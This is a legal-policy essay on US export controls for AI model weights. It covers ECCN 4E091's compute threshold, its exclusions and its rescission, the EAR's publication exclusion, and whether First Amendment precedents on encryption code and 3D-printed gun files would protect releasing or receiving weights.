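The EAR define software as one or more programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. Weights are numbers rather than instructions. A separate program uses them in its calculations, so on a literal reading they look more like data than software.

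"Technology" fits better, since it includes information needed to operate an item, and the program that runs a model produces meaningless output without trained weights. But technology in the ordinary sense is information people can learn from, as an engineer learns how to build a machine by studying its blueprint. Nobody learns much from reading a trillion numbers. A copy of the weights is valuable because it works, which makes it resemble a finished program.

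The Bureau of Industry and Security treats model weights as subject to the EAR. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that created 4E091, describes AI models as "software programs" but puts their weights in that entry, whose letter E marks it as technology. If weights were neither software nor technology, they would fall outside the EAR, as a hospital's patient records do.

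Whether weights are classed as technology or treated like object code affects a company's own staff. If they are technology, an American company that lets a foreign engineer in California open the file can be making a "deemed export." The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. BIS classified weights as technology, then exempted people who work for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models initially had no such exemption.

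### Why control the weights?

Rozenshtein's view that weights are the clearest fit for export controls is understandable, because the owner of a file of weights knows what it is sending and to whom. Know-how that spreads through conversations and research papers is much harder to track.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also gave a practical reason for controlling weights. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public, or a rival can work them out. Training new weights for an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. A rival that lacks both the weights and the chips therefore can't do much with the code.

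Model weights are hard to contain. BIS acknowledged that anyone can store and copy them with basic computer equipment, and that a single leak could spread them around the world. In the law-review note *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. She thinks this is why agencies have adopted so few, and why the existing ones cover only niche models whose weights aren't public.

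Her argument is strongest for weights that strangers have already copied. It's weaker for weights that one company keeps secret, because a licence requirement gives that company a legal duty as well as a commercial reason to protect them. But a company that already guards its weights might not change much. The control would mainly affect companies that wanted to store weights on servers abroad, as they often do to serve foreign customers faster.

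### How ECCN 4E091 worked

The entry covered the weights of a model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. BIS explained how to count them. For each piece of training data, a simple network does about two operations per weight to produce an output and another four to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is therefore roughly:

operations = 6 × (number of weights) × (pieces of training data)

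Training a model with a trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The Chinese laboratory's 1,000 chips would take nearly eight years to do this if they were H100s working on 16-bit numbers at 40% of their top speed.

Developers had to count the operations used in later training as well as the initial run. If more than 10% of the operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer also had to count the operations that generated the data. If that model's weights were unpublished too, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. BIS evidently had distillation in mind, since without these additions a company could have trained a small model on a large one's answers and exported the small one freely.

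Once a model reached the threshold, its owner needed a licence to send the weights to any country. BIS would presume denial for most destinations. A licence exception covered companies based in the United States and the 18 partner countries, including most of their sites elsewhere, if they met security requirements. The entry also covered foreign models. A French company that trained a large enough model outside the United States on chips subject to the EAR could need an American licence to send the weights to Brazil.

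Under BIS's 2009 cloud opinion, there may be no obvious exporter when a foreign customer trains a model in Virginia and downloads the weights. BIS also tried to address this problem in its 2025 rule, by directing cloud providers to treat some customers' training runs as a warning sign. A provider helping to train a covered model for a company based outside the partner countries was supposed to ask whether the customer would export the model. A provider that didn't ask risked aiding a violation.

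Two exclusions narrowed the control considerably. The first covered published weights for models of any size. It also covered private versions of published models if the extra training stayed within a limit. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a note from an American law firm, the limit was 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. A company could therefore adapt an open model for its own customers within that limit without bringing it under the entry.

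The other exclusion was for closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal or smuggle such a model when a better one was free. But the rule measured weakness by training operations. It excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods.

Suppose that number was 1.5 × 10^26. The entry would then have applied as follows:

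| Model | Covered by 4E091? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, 5 × 10^25 operations | No | Below 10^26 |
| Closed, 1.2 × 10^26 | No | Below the number needed to match the best open model |
| Closed, 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Above both numbers |
| Closed, 9 × 10^25, trained mostly on unpublished answers from a closed model that took 8 × 10^25 | Yes | The combined total is at least 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Published, 3 × 10^26 | No | Anyone can download it |

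The model in the second row might be better than the best open model. BIS noted that closed developers had secret methods that got more out of the same computing power. If the company in that row had such methods, the exclusion would have exempted the kind of model the entry was meant to control.

The exclusion also applied regardless of where the best open model came from. If a Chinese company had published a stronger one, American companies could have exported more of their closed models without a licence. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid pointless controls, but it would have given foreign developers some influence over which models American law controlled.

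### Was 10^26 the right threshold?

In January 2025, the training threshold was, by Perkins Coie's estimate, roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models, so the entry covered no existing model. BIS was targeting the next generation, which government experts expected to make dangerous activities considerably easier. It did not control smaller models because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign companies had comparable models.

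A fixed threshold for training operations turned out to be a poor way to identify the most capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability.

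If BIS had enforced 4E091, Anthropic could probably have sent many of those models' weights abroad without a licence under the entry, but Kaplan's figures may not follow BIS's counting rules. For example, a Claude model trained heavily on an earlier Claude model's answers could be below 10^26 operations by Anthropic's count and above it by BIS's.

BIS had described operations as a reasonable proxy for performance, but the consensus it cited assumed "a fixed model architecture". Architectures and training methods keep improving, so a given level of capability takes fewer operations each year. The threshold would have had to fall to keep covering the same capability, but under 4E091 the 10^26 figure was fixed, and the number linked to the best open model could rise as open models improved but not fall. BIS ruled out decreases to give exporters certainty.

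It was also hard to verify whether a model was above the threshold. Only the developer reliably knows how much computing power was used to train a model, and BIS let developers classify their own models using official guidance. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. An official who relied on outside estimates might therefore have accused a company of exporting a controlled model when the model was below the threshold.

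The computing threshold was still useful because a developer sets its computing budget before training, so it would know early whether it was likely to need a licence. Capability tests come later, and developers and officials can disagree about which tests matter. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available. The June 2026 executive order on frontier models instead used a classified benchmark, which tracks capability more directly but makes the result harder for a developer to predict.

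### When did the control end?

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department said in a press release that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The headline included the word "rescission", which partly explains why some commentary describes 4E091 as repealed in 2025.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce wrote in one version of the press release that it had "announced" the rescission, and in another that it had "initiated" it. Commerce told GAO that the announcement only started the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. On 12 May 2026, GAO concluded that the rule was still legally in effect, a year after Commerce had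 stopped enforcing it. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

The law firm Pillsbury observed that the situation left companies to make risk-based decisions about compliance. A company that exported covered weights in early 2026 without a licence would have broken a rule that the government had publicly promised not to enforce. That promise would have been a strong defence, but a careful lawyer might still have worried about enforcement by a later administration.

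BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster confirms that this removed 4E091. In the rescission document, BIS says the rule "has never been enforced".

### What counts as published?

The exclusion for open weights existed before 4E091 and has remained in force after it. Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software is published when the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on a public website is enough, as is putting it in a public library or selling it to anyone who wants to buy it. Once something is published, it no longer matters who downloads it.

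Section 734.7 covers material that "has been made available" to the public, which leaves some doubt about the first posting of a model's weights. The weights are still private just before the developer uploads them, so one could argue that the upload exports unpublished weights.

BIS hasn't interpreted the exclusion this way. For years it printed guidance alongside the regulations saying they don't cover technology that the transaction itself makes public. Section 734.7 also protects authors who send unpublished work to editors or conference organisers intending to publish it. In the 2025 rule, BIS defended letting developers publish weights "without a license", which makes little sense if the first upload needs one.

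But BIS presented this as a decision it could revisit. It said the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now" and that it wasn't imposing controls "today". It could try to amend section 734.7 so that developers of some models needed permission before posting. It could also send an is-informed letter to a company that was about to post, while the weights were still private. The company could cite BIS's past statements in response and argue that requiring a license before publication is unconstitutional.

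Sharing weights privately before a launch is riskier. Developers often give chipmakers and hosting companies an early copy so that the model works on their systems at release. If a recipient is abroad and has agreed to keep the weights secret, the developer has exported something unpublished. That matters only if the weights need a licence, but a plan to publish them the following week probably doesn't count as publication.

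Many models described as open come with conditions. The weights probably still count as published if anyone can download them after entering a name in a form. They are not available to the public if the developer chooses which applicants to accept, or if the licence lets researchers use them but forbids passing copies on.

Section 734.7 covers only limits on sharing, not limits on use. Meta's licences for its Llama models, for example, have allowed people to redistribute the weights but required companies with over 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. That condition probably doesn't stop the weights from being published. BIS's encryption rules support this reading, since source code can count as publicly available even if companies must pay a royalty to sell products based on it.

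A developer that posts its weights but forbids anyone to share them with people in China is restricting further sharing, so the weights may not count as published and may remain subject to the EAR. Oddly, a less cautious developer that posted the same file with no conditions would be free of the regulations.

### Encryption code and printable guns

BIS has already narrowed the exclusion for some software, such as encryption code, which must meet further conditions. The regulations treat encryption software more like a physical device than a textbook, stating that BIS controls it "because of its functional capacity, and not because of any informational value".

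For a long time, the main condition was that a developer who posted encryption source code had to email BIS and the National Security Agency a copy or the web address. In 2021 BIS dropped this requirement for code that uses standard cryptography but kept it for non-standard cryptography. Object code made from qualifying source code also qualifies.

Under another limit in section 734.7, added in 2020, a computer file that is ready for a 3D printer or similar machine to make a gun, or a gun's frame or receiver, remains subject to the EAR even after someone posts it online. Such a file may be a closer comparison to model weights than encryption source code is, because people can read source code and learn from it, while a printable gun file, like a file of weights, is mostly useful for giving to a machine.

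BIS could write a similar paragraph for weights. Under a mild version, modelled on the encryption rule, developers would notify the government when they post a model above some level of capability. An email on the day of release wouldn't stop anyone from downloading the model, but officials would know what to examine. With a month's notice, they would have time to test it before release. A strict version, modelled on the rule for gun files, would require a licence. This would effectively prohibit open release of the models it covered, because a developer can't screen everyone who might download them.

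The precedents show that BIS doesn't regard publication as automatically removing an item from export controls. They offer less evidence about whether a new exception would work. Encryption code spread widely despite the controls, and by 2021 BIS had decided that it no longer needed most of the email notifications.

### Why can a company give weights to everyone but not to one firm?

Suppose BIS had enforced 4E091 and an American company had a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, well above any open model. The company would have needed a licence to send the weights to a single medical-software firm in Brazil, and BIS would have presumed denial. But it could have published the same weights without a licence, which would have let anyone download them, including the Brazilian firm and the Chinese army.

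Controlling the private sale of weights but not their publication looks absurd if the purpose of the law is to keep them from the Chinese army. The best defence is that publication benefits many people, while a private sale mainly benefits the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that open weights let small companies build products that the leading laboratories wouldn't, such as translation software. Open weights also let independent researchers and governments look for dangers and develop defences.

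Companies also have a strong financial reason to keep their best models private, because they can no longer charge competitors for weights they have published. BIS observed that the most advanced open models were less capable than the most advanced closed ones, and it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As long as that remains true, the exclusion mostly exempts models whose export a licence requirement would do little to prevent.

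This is a good defence of the exclusion as a general rule, but not of every release. The defence depends on the best models staying closed, and a company might publish one to weaken a competitor or because it believes in openness. BIS justified its strict licensing policy by warning that a terrorist group with an advanced model's weights could gain permanent access to all the model's abilities. That danger is greater when anyone can download the weights than when one company in Brazil has them. If a model would help amateurs make biological weapons, the benefit to translation software is a weak reason to let its developer publish the weights.

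Since 4E091 was removed, the control list has had no entry for the weights of advanced general-purpose models, so the paradox no longer arises in the case of the Brazilian firm. A sharper version remains, because an American company still needs a licence to send unpublished weights to a known Chinese military-intelligence agency but not to post them on a website that the agency reads.

### A public page or a private link

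A Chinese laboratory can download an American model's weights from a public page without anyone needing an export licence, provided the developer lets people share them freely. This applies regardless of the model's size or the laboratory's nationality.

If the company sends the laboratory a private link instead, the weights are subject to the EAR. Until November 2026, the company would, on paper, have needed a licence to send a model covered by 4E091, and its application would have faced a presumption of denial. Now the weights would ordinarily be EAR99, the category for unlisted items, and the company could send them without a licence to a Chinese business with no military ties. A specialised model might fall under another entry, such as the one for technology used to develop intrusion software. The company would also have to check that neither the recipient nor the use is prohibited.

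American export rules are therefore stricter about 1,000 H200 chips than about the finished weights of a leading American model. In practice, the laboratory is unlikely to get the private link, because a company has little reason to give a competitor its most valuable file. BIS could also stop the transfer with an is-informed letter. It would have a stronger legal basis than it had with Anthropic in June, because this time the model itself would leave the country.

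## Does free-speech law protect the release of weights?

BIS exempts published weights from its controls under a regulation that it wrote and could amend. If it tried to require a licence for posting weights, a developer would probably sue under the First Amendment, and it's hard to predict who would win. No American court appears to have decided whether weights are speech, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether computer code is speech.

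The closest precedents come from federal appeals courts, in disputes over encryption software and files for 3D-printing guns. Most of these courts cover a group of states, called a circuit, and their published rulings bind the trial courts there. Judges elsewhere are free to disagree.

### The encryption cases

Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. The State Department, which then controlled encryption exports, told him he needed a licence to share either the source code or a paper describing it, and refused to grant one. Bernstein sued and won. By the time the government's appeal reached the Ninth Circuit, the Commerce Department had taken over the controls, so the rules in dispute were part of the EAR.

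In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of the three judges held that the rules on publishing encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Judge Fletcher found that the rules made scientists get permission before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. The majority first had to decide whether source code was expressive. They concluded that it was because cryptographers wrote it for one another to read, so that colleagues could test a claim or find a mistake. The court expressed no opinion on machine-executable object code.

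*Bernstein*, often cited for the idea that "code is speech", doesn't bind any court. In September 1999 Chief Judge Hug (1999) ordered a larger panel to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The rehearing never happened because the government settled and let Bernstein post his work. The ruling most favourable to developers therefore has no legal force where they would be most likely to sue, since Anthropic and OpenAI both have their headquarters in San Francisco, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

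Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. The trial court found that source code was not expressive enough for First Amendment protection. Chief Judge Martin of the Sixth Circuit disagreed and compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

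The Sixth Circuit agreed with Junger on that point in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) but did not overturn the rules. It sent the case back to the trial court because BIS had amended them and Junger might no longer be able to challenge them in the same way. The decision is binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but it concerns source code and gives little guidance on weights, which people can't read.

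The third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), involved a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs, which Eric Corley had posted online as both source code and object code. The Second Circuit accepted that either form could be speech when one programmer sends it to another. It still upheld a federal law against distributing the program, because the law targeted what the program made a computer do. The court also said that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech. *Corley* is binding in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. A developer can cite it to show that machine-readable files may be speech, but the government can cite it to show that the law may restrict them anyway.

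### Files for printing guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol. In 2013 the State Department, citing the export rules for weapons, told the company to take its files down. The company sued and asked the courts to suspend the restriction while the case continued.

In 2016, the Fifth Circuit refused to block the restriction on the company's 3D-printed gun files. Atherton reports in *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren't Free Speech, Court Rules* that the court weighed possibly permanent harm to national security against possibly temporary harm to the company's rights. The court didn't decide whether the files were speech, despite the article's headline. Judge Edith Jones dissented because she thought the restriction was a prior restraint and that her colleagues had shown no regard for the First Amendment.

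The Fifth Circuit's reasoning could be a serious problem for an AI developer. A release of weights can't be undone, so the government could always argue that the harm from release is permanent and the harm from delay is temporary. A lawsuit can take years, and a leading model may be out of date in months, so the government might keep a model off the internet for its whole useful life without proving that it had the power to do so.

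The federal government later settled with Defense Distributed. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that New Jersey then made it a crime to give such files to people who weren't licensed gun manufacturers. Defense Distributed challenged that law too, but the Third Circuit unanimously ruled against the company in February 2026.

In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause reread the encryption cases and concluded that they don't make all code speech. Her court held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that whoever invokes it must show that the particular use at issue communicates ideas. The amendment doesn't cover "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. A court has to look at the code's technical form and purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, the code communicates.

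Krause rejected Junger's comparison with music. She reasoned that playing or writing music is always expressive, but code can make something happen without expressing anything. She thought code was more like a navigational chart, which courts have treated as a technical tool even though it contains information.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint described its files too vaguely for the judges to tell what they did or expressed, so the ruling did not establish that gun files are unprotected. The company had declined the trial court's offer to let it add details. A developer that sued over weights would presumably explain in detail who reads them and why. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the decision as improving technology companies' chances, since the court confirmed that code can be speech.

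Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing that the circuits now disagree. It asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey initially chose not to respond, but the Court asked it to, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The request suggests some interest, but the Court rejects most petitions even after asking for a response. The company has also raised a dispute about which court should have heard the case, so the justices could take the case without ruling on code.

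In a similar dispute, California sued a Florida company over gun blueprint files in February 2026, and the company countersued on free-speech grounds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bonta 'Ghost Gun' Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026).

### The argument that weights are speech

The usual argument for protecting weights is that code is speech, weights are like code, and posting them online is publication, which the First Amendment protects.

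The cases support the first step only in part. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reads *Bernstein* as establishing only that something can be code and still be speech. He borrows an objection to *Junger* from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who argues that a padlock isn't speech even though handing someone a padlock is the best way to show how it works. Otherwise, robbing a bank would also be speech, because it's an effective way to teach bank robbery.

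The second step is weaker. Rozenshtein compares the source code of a toy model with its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert learns nothing from reading the weights. People use weights mainly to make a machine do something, so weights are more like object code than like the source code in *Bernstein*.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar conclusion but separate a model's parts. They think the First Amendment probably does protect the algorithms for training and running a model, because engineers write, teach and discuss them. Nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one. (They also say the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code in *Bernstein*. In fact it left the question open, so the precedent is less helpful to them than they suggest.)

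Trevino and Nikolich (2026) argue in *Securing the Weights* that weights are "predominantly functional" and that people don't use them to communicate, so sharing them is conduct, not speech. This describes most downloads well, because someone who downloads an open model usually wants to run it and wouldn't mind if the file were impossible to inspect.

But some researchers do study weights, and they need the file itself to learn how a model stores a fact or whether its developer has trained in a hidden behaviour. They analyse it with software, as astronomers do with telescope data. Rozenshtein considers the comparison with scientific data and replies that, even if the First Amendment protects such data, weights are mainly used to run a model rather than to describe the world.

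That reply answers the claim that all weights are speech, but it is less convincing against a university laboratory that posts a model's weights so that others can check its paper. The *Bernstein* judges relied on the same kind of use when they pointed to testing and peer review. Krause's approach could also help the laboratory, since she asks about the particular use that a law burdens. If a court asked only what weights are *predominantly* for, the laboratory would lose because of how everyone else uses them.

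### The interests of readers and researchers

The third step of the argument, that publishing weights is the protected act, has support from people who care more about the recipients than about the developer. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment to the Commerce Department, which was considering how to regulate open models. The comment, which leading civil-society groups and academics signed, included a warning quoted by Rozenshtein that export controls on publishing weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". It said only that courts *may* find a First Amendment problem, which is easier to defend than the general right to distribute weights that Rozenshtein set out to refute.

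Barthold (2026) makes a bolder argument in *AI + 1A*, a paper for TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes most regulation of online speech. He relies on a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it protected a man's right to possess obscene films at home. Barthold thinks it would be odd if Americans had a right to receive this material but not an AI model's answers, and he doesn't think it matters whether a human wrote the text.

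Barthold's argument is about a model's answers, but it can be extended to weights, because an American who can't get a model's weights may also be unable to get its answers. Rozenshtein accepts a version of this. The government couldn't ban a video game just because its object code isn't speech, and he thinks limits on sharing weights might likewise violate users' rights. But he considers the problem rare, because most people use hosted models and don't need the weights.

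The argument that access to a hosted model is an adequate substitute for the weights was stronger in 2024 than it is now. When Commerce sent its letter in June 2026, Anthropic switched off two hosted models for everybody within hours. Anyone with a copy of the weights could have kept running the models. A host can also refuse to answer questions that an open model would answer, and it can see what its customers ask. So hosted access isn't always adequate, although it would be for most people's ordinary purposes.

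Rozenshtein also acknowledges that someone might post weights as a protest, for example against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to suppressing the message and restricted no more expression than necessary.

Based on the existing cases, courts seem unlikely to recognise a general right to post any model's weights, but a researcher's claim looks considerably stronger. A group that wanted to challenge a licence requirement would be wise to find a university laboratory that the rule had stopped from publishing and have it sue first.

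### What the government would have to prove

Even if a court decided that weights were speech, the government could still restrict them. How hard that would be depends partly on whether the rule is based on what the speech says. A ban on loudspeakers after midnight is "content-neutral", but a ban on loudspeakers used to criticise the mayor is "content-based". Prior restraints face further hurdles. The main tests are:

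| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate scrutiny | The rule doesn't depend on content | The rule serves an important interest and doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | The rule depends on content | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Licensing safeguards | Speakers need official permission | Officials follow clear standards and decide promptly, a court can review a refusal, and the government has to justify it |
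| Classic prior restraint | An official or judge forbids a particular publication | Publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm |

More than one test can apply to the same rule. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) points out that the choice between intermediate and strict scrutiny often decides the case, since laws rarely survive strict scrutiny.

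The test for a classic prior restraint comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court ruled against the government's attempt to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The usual summary of the standard, "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, comes from one justice's separate opinion.

In 1979, the government got a federal judge to forbid *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. Mark and Scher note that the order came only from a trial court and that officials had direct evidence of what hydrogen bombs can do. With a new AI model, officials may have only forecasts and test results.

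### Applying the tests to a licence for open release

If BIS required a licence to publish the weights of any model trained with more than a certain number of operations, the rule would look content-neutral, because the threshold would not depend on what the model discusses. The government would prefer that, since the rule would probably face only intermediate scrutiny. But Kaplan's figures for the Claude models of 2026 show how poorly such a threshold can identify the most capable models. Even under intermediate scrutiny, a rule would be harder to justify if it covered a harmless model trained inefficiently but left out a dangerous one trained efficiently.

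A rule based on tests of dangerous capabilities would make more sense as policy. BIS might require a licence if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. But officials would judge the model partly by reading its answers, so a court could find the rule content-based. Mark and Scher think such a system would probably contain both content-based and content-neutral rules. The government's best reply is that it cares about what people can do with the model, as with the DVD program in *Corley*.

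BIS would therefore have to choose between a rule that is easier to defend as neutral but less accurate, and a more accurate rule that may face strict scrutiny.

The government would also have to fix its licensing procedure. Courts usually require the licensing safeguards when officials can refuse permission because of what someone wants to say, and even a content-neutral permit system needs adequate standards. Ordinary export licensing does badly by these standards. A presumption of denial puts the burden of justification on the applicant, when it should be on the government. The general grounds for refusal, national security and foreign policy, are extremely broad. ECRA also exempts most of BIS's decisions from the usual rules on judicial review, although courts can generally still hear constitutional claims.

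Fletcher found much the same faults in 1999. *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, quotes her complaint that the government could "restrain speech indefinitely with no clear criteria for review". Congress could avoid some of these faults by setting a deadline and a published standard, and by making BIS prove its case to a judge. An is-informed letter to a company about to post its weights would be much harder to defend, because it would forbid a particular speaker from publishing a particular work, which is close to a classic prior restraint.

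A duty to notify the government before release would be easier to defend than a licence, especially if the developer could go ahead without waiting for an answer. It could still be challenged, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe xAI's challenge to a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law but warned that xAI might eventually win. Sokhansanj and Arnold think disclosure rules are safer when they require facts rather than opinions. A notice containing a model's name, size and release date would seem to qualify.

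### How much would courts defer on national security?

Courts often accept the government's predictions about national security, even in speech cases. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American group wanted to teach two designated terrorist organisations how to use international law and resolve disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on this, reasoning that even harmless help could free up resources for violence. The government didn't have to prove that either organisation was about to attack the United States.

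Mark and Scher think the same reasoning would help the government defend limits on open models, since a dangerous model would save terrorists time and money. They have a point about future harms, but the comparison isn't very close. The Court in *Holder* stressed that the law covered only support given to, or coordinated with, particular foreign groups, and that people could still speak independently. Posting weights for everyone looks more like independent speech. *Holder* would much better support a rule against sending weights privately to a terrorist group.

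The Supreme Court deferred to the government again in January 2025, when it upheld a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or see it banned in the United States. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's judgement about the risk that China would collect Americans' data. Barthold thinks this was a mistake. For now, the decision is a helpful precedent for officials who want to restrict a technology because of China, particularly if the restriction doesn't depend on what anyone says.

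Deference still has limits, as the Pentagon Papers case shows. Congress passed the TikTok law after long debate, whereas Lutnick imposed his June 2026 restriction by private letter. He cited a rule on military intelligence but didn't explain which such uses the models would support. A court asked to defer to a similar letter about weights would reasonably want to see the evidence behind it.

The government would also have to explain what the restriction achieved. If a Chinese company had already posted equally capable weights, stopping an American company from publishing its own would do little for national security. This objection would be weaker for a model well ahead of any open one, which is the kind BIS would have most reason to control.

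A court might also ask whether BIS could use a milder measure. Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its site and refuses to provide its files to people abroad or to unlicensed people in New Jersey. An AI developer could screen downloaders too, but the government would have a fairly good argument that screening wasn't enough, because a single approved user could post the file for everybody else.

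### Chips, rented computing power and hosted models

The other three routes also raise free-speech questions, but most of them are easier for the government.

Selling a chip doesn't express anything, and courts rarely apply the First Amendment to a rule that doesn't target speech just because it makes someone's speech more expensive. A lawyer could compare chips to printing presses and cite the Supreme Court's 1983 decision striking down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. But that tax singled out the press, while BIS restricts chips by performance and destination, whether or not the buyer will use them to produce speech.

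Renting out chips is slightly closer to speech, because customers use them to process and send information. An American customer could object if the government cut off computing power because of what the customer was writing or researching. But a limit based on the number of chips and where the customer is headquartered doesn't depend on what the customer is writing or researching. The provider is selling computation, and usually doesn't know what the customer is trying to say.

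The argument about posting weights doesn't apply to hosted models, because the provider doesn't publish them. But the user receives words, which look much more like speech than weights do, so in this respect the claim to protection is stronger. Trevino and Nikolich would deny protection to weights, but they think their view is consistent with protecting people's right to receive a model's answers. Mark and Scher similarly expect courts to protect text that people use a model to create, though not to treat the model itself as a speaker.

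Barthold adds that the company behind a model makes editorial choices when it selects training data and decides what the model should refuse to say. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' decisions about which posts to show as protected editorial activity. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked in a separate opinion whether this still holds when a company leaves the decision to an AI system. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida raised the same doubt in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's words as speech. The case later settled. Barthold replies that creators don't have to foresee every detail of their work, and gives the example of Jackson Pollock, who didn't know where every drop of paint would land.

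Even if answers are speech, an order to stop serving one company in China wouldn't prevent any American from reading anything. But the June 2026 order caused Americans to lose access too. Barthold cites a case that fits well, *Smith v. California* (1959). The Supreme Court refused to let Los Angeles hold a bookseller responsible for every obscene book in his shop, because he would have protected himself by stocking fewer books of all kinds, which would have hurt his customers. The government could answer that it never told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Los Angeles hadn't told the bookseller to stop selling lawful books either.

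### The Berman Amendment and the Legion lawsuit

The sanctions statutes also give free speech some protection. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict transactions with foreigners during a declared emergency, and the Treasury bases most of its sanctions on it. In 1988 Congress added the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using these powers to restrict imports or exports of "informational materials", even indirectly. Congress later clarified that this applies to any format, and listed films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds among its examples.

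In 2020 federal judges used the amendment to block restrictions that the Commerce Department tried to place on TikTok under IEEPA, because the app carried users' videos and other informational material.

The Berman Amendment doesn't limit export controls under ECRA, because Congress wrote it as an exception to the powers in IEEPA. BIS relied on IEEPA for many years after an older export statute lapsed, but in 2018 Congress passed ECRA, which gave BIS separate powers and didn't include an equivalent of the Berman Amendment. The closest equivalent in the EAR is the exclusion for published information in section 734.7. Harvard Law Review describes both the amendment and the exclusion as broadly protecting free access to information. However, BIS can amend the exclusion itself, while only Congress can change the Berman Amendment.

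If the Treasury tried to stop Americans from posting weights, a developer could argue that a file of weights is informational material in a new format. The Treasury might reply that the file is a working tool, and that the amendment has an exception for some items subject to national-security export controls. The Treasury's regulations also exempt only material that already exists, such as a photograph, so they may not cover an answer that a hosted model hasn't written yet.

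Legion LegalTech raised the informational-materials argument when it sued over the June order. As an American customer, it was in a good position to complain about losing access. MLex reports that it had a contractual right to use Fable, and The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm.

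But the Berman Amendment doesn't apply to ECRA or the EAR, which Lutnick had relied on. The argument would have mattered mainly if the government had fallen back on IEEPA to defend the order. Legion seems to have anticipated this, since it claimed that the order exceeded both ECRA and IEEPA. A First Amendment claim would have applied whichever statute the government used. Legion dropped the suit before the court ruled on any of this.

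### Whose rights would protect the laboratory's download?

The Chinese laboratory couldn't bring a First Amendment claim itself, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The laboratory would have to rely on claims by Americans who wanted to publish or download the weights.

If BIS required a licence for public release, an American developer could sue, and so could an American university that wanted to study the model. If they won, the developer could post the weights on a public page and the laboratory could download them like anybody else.

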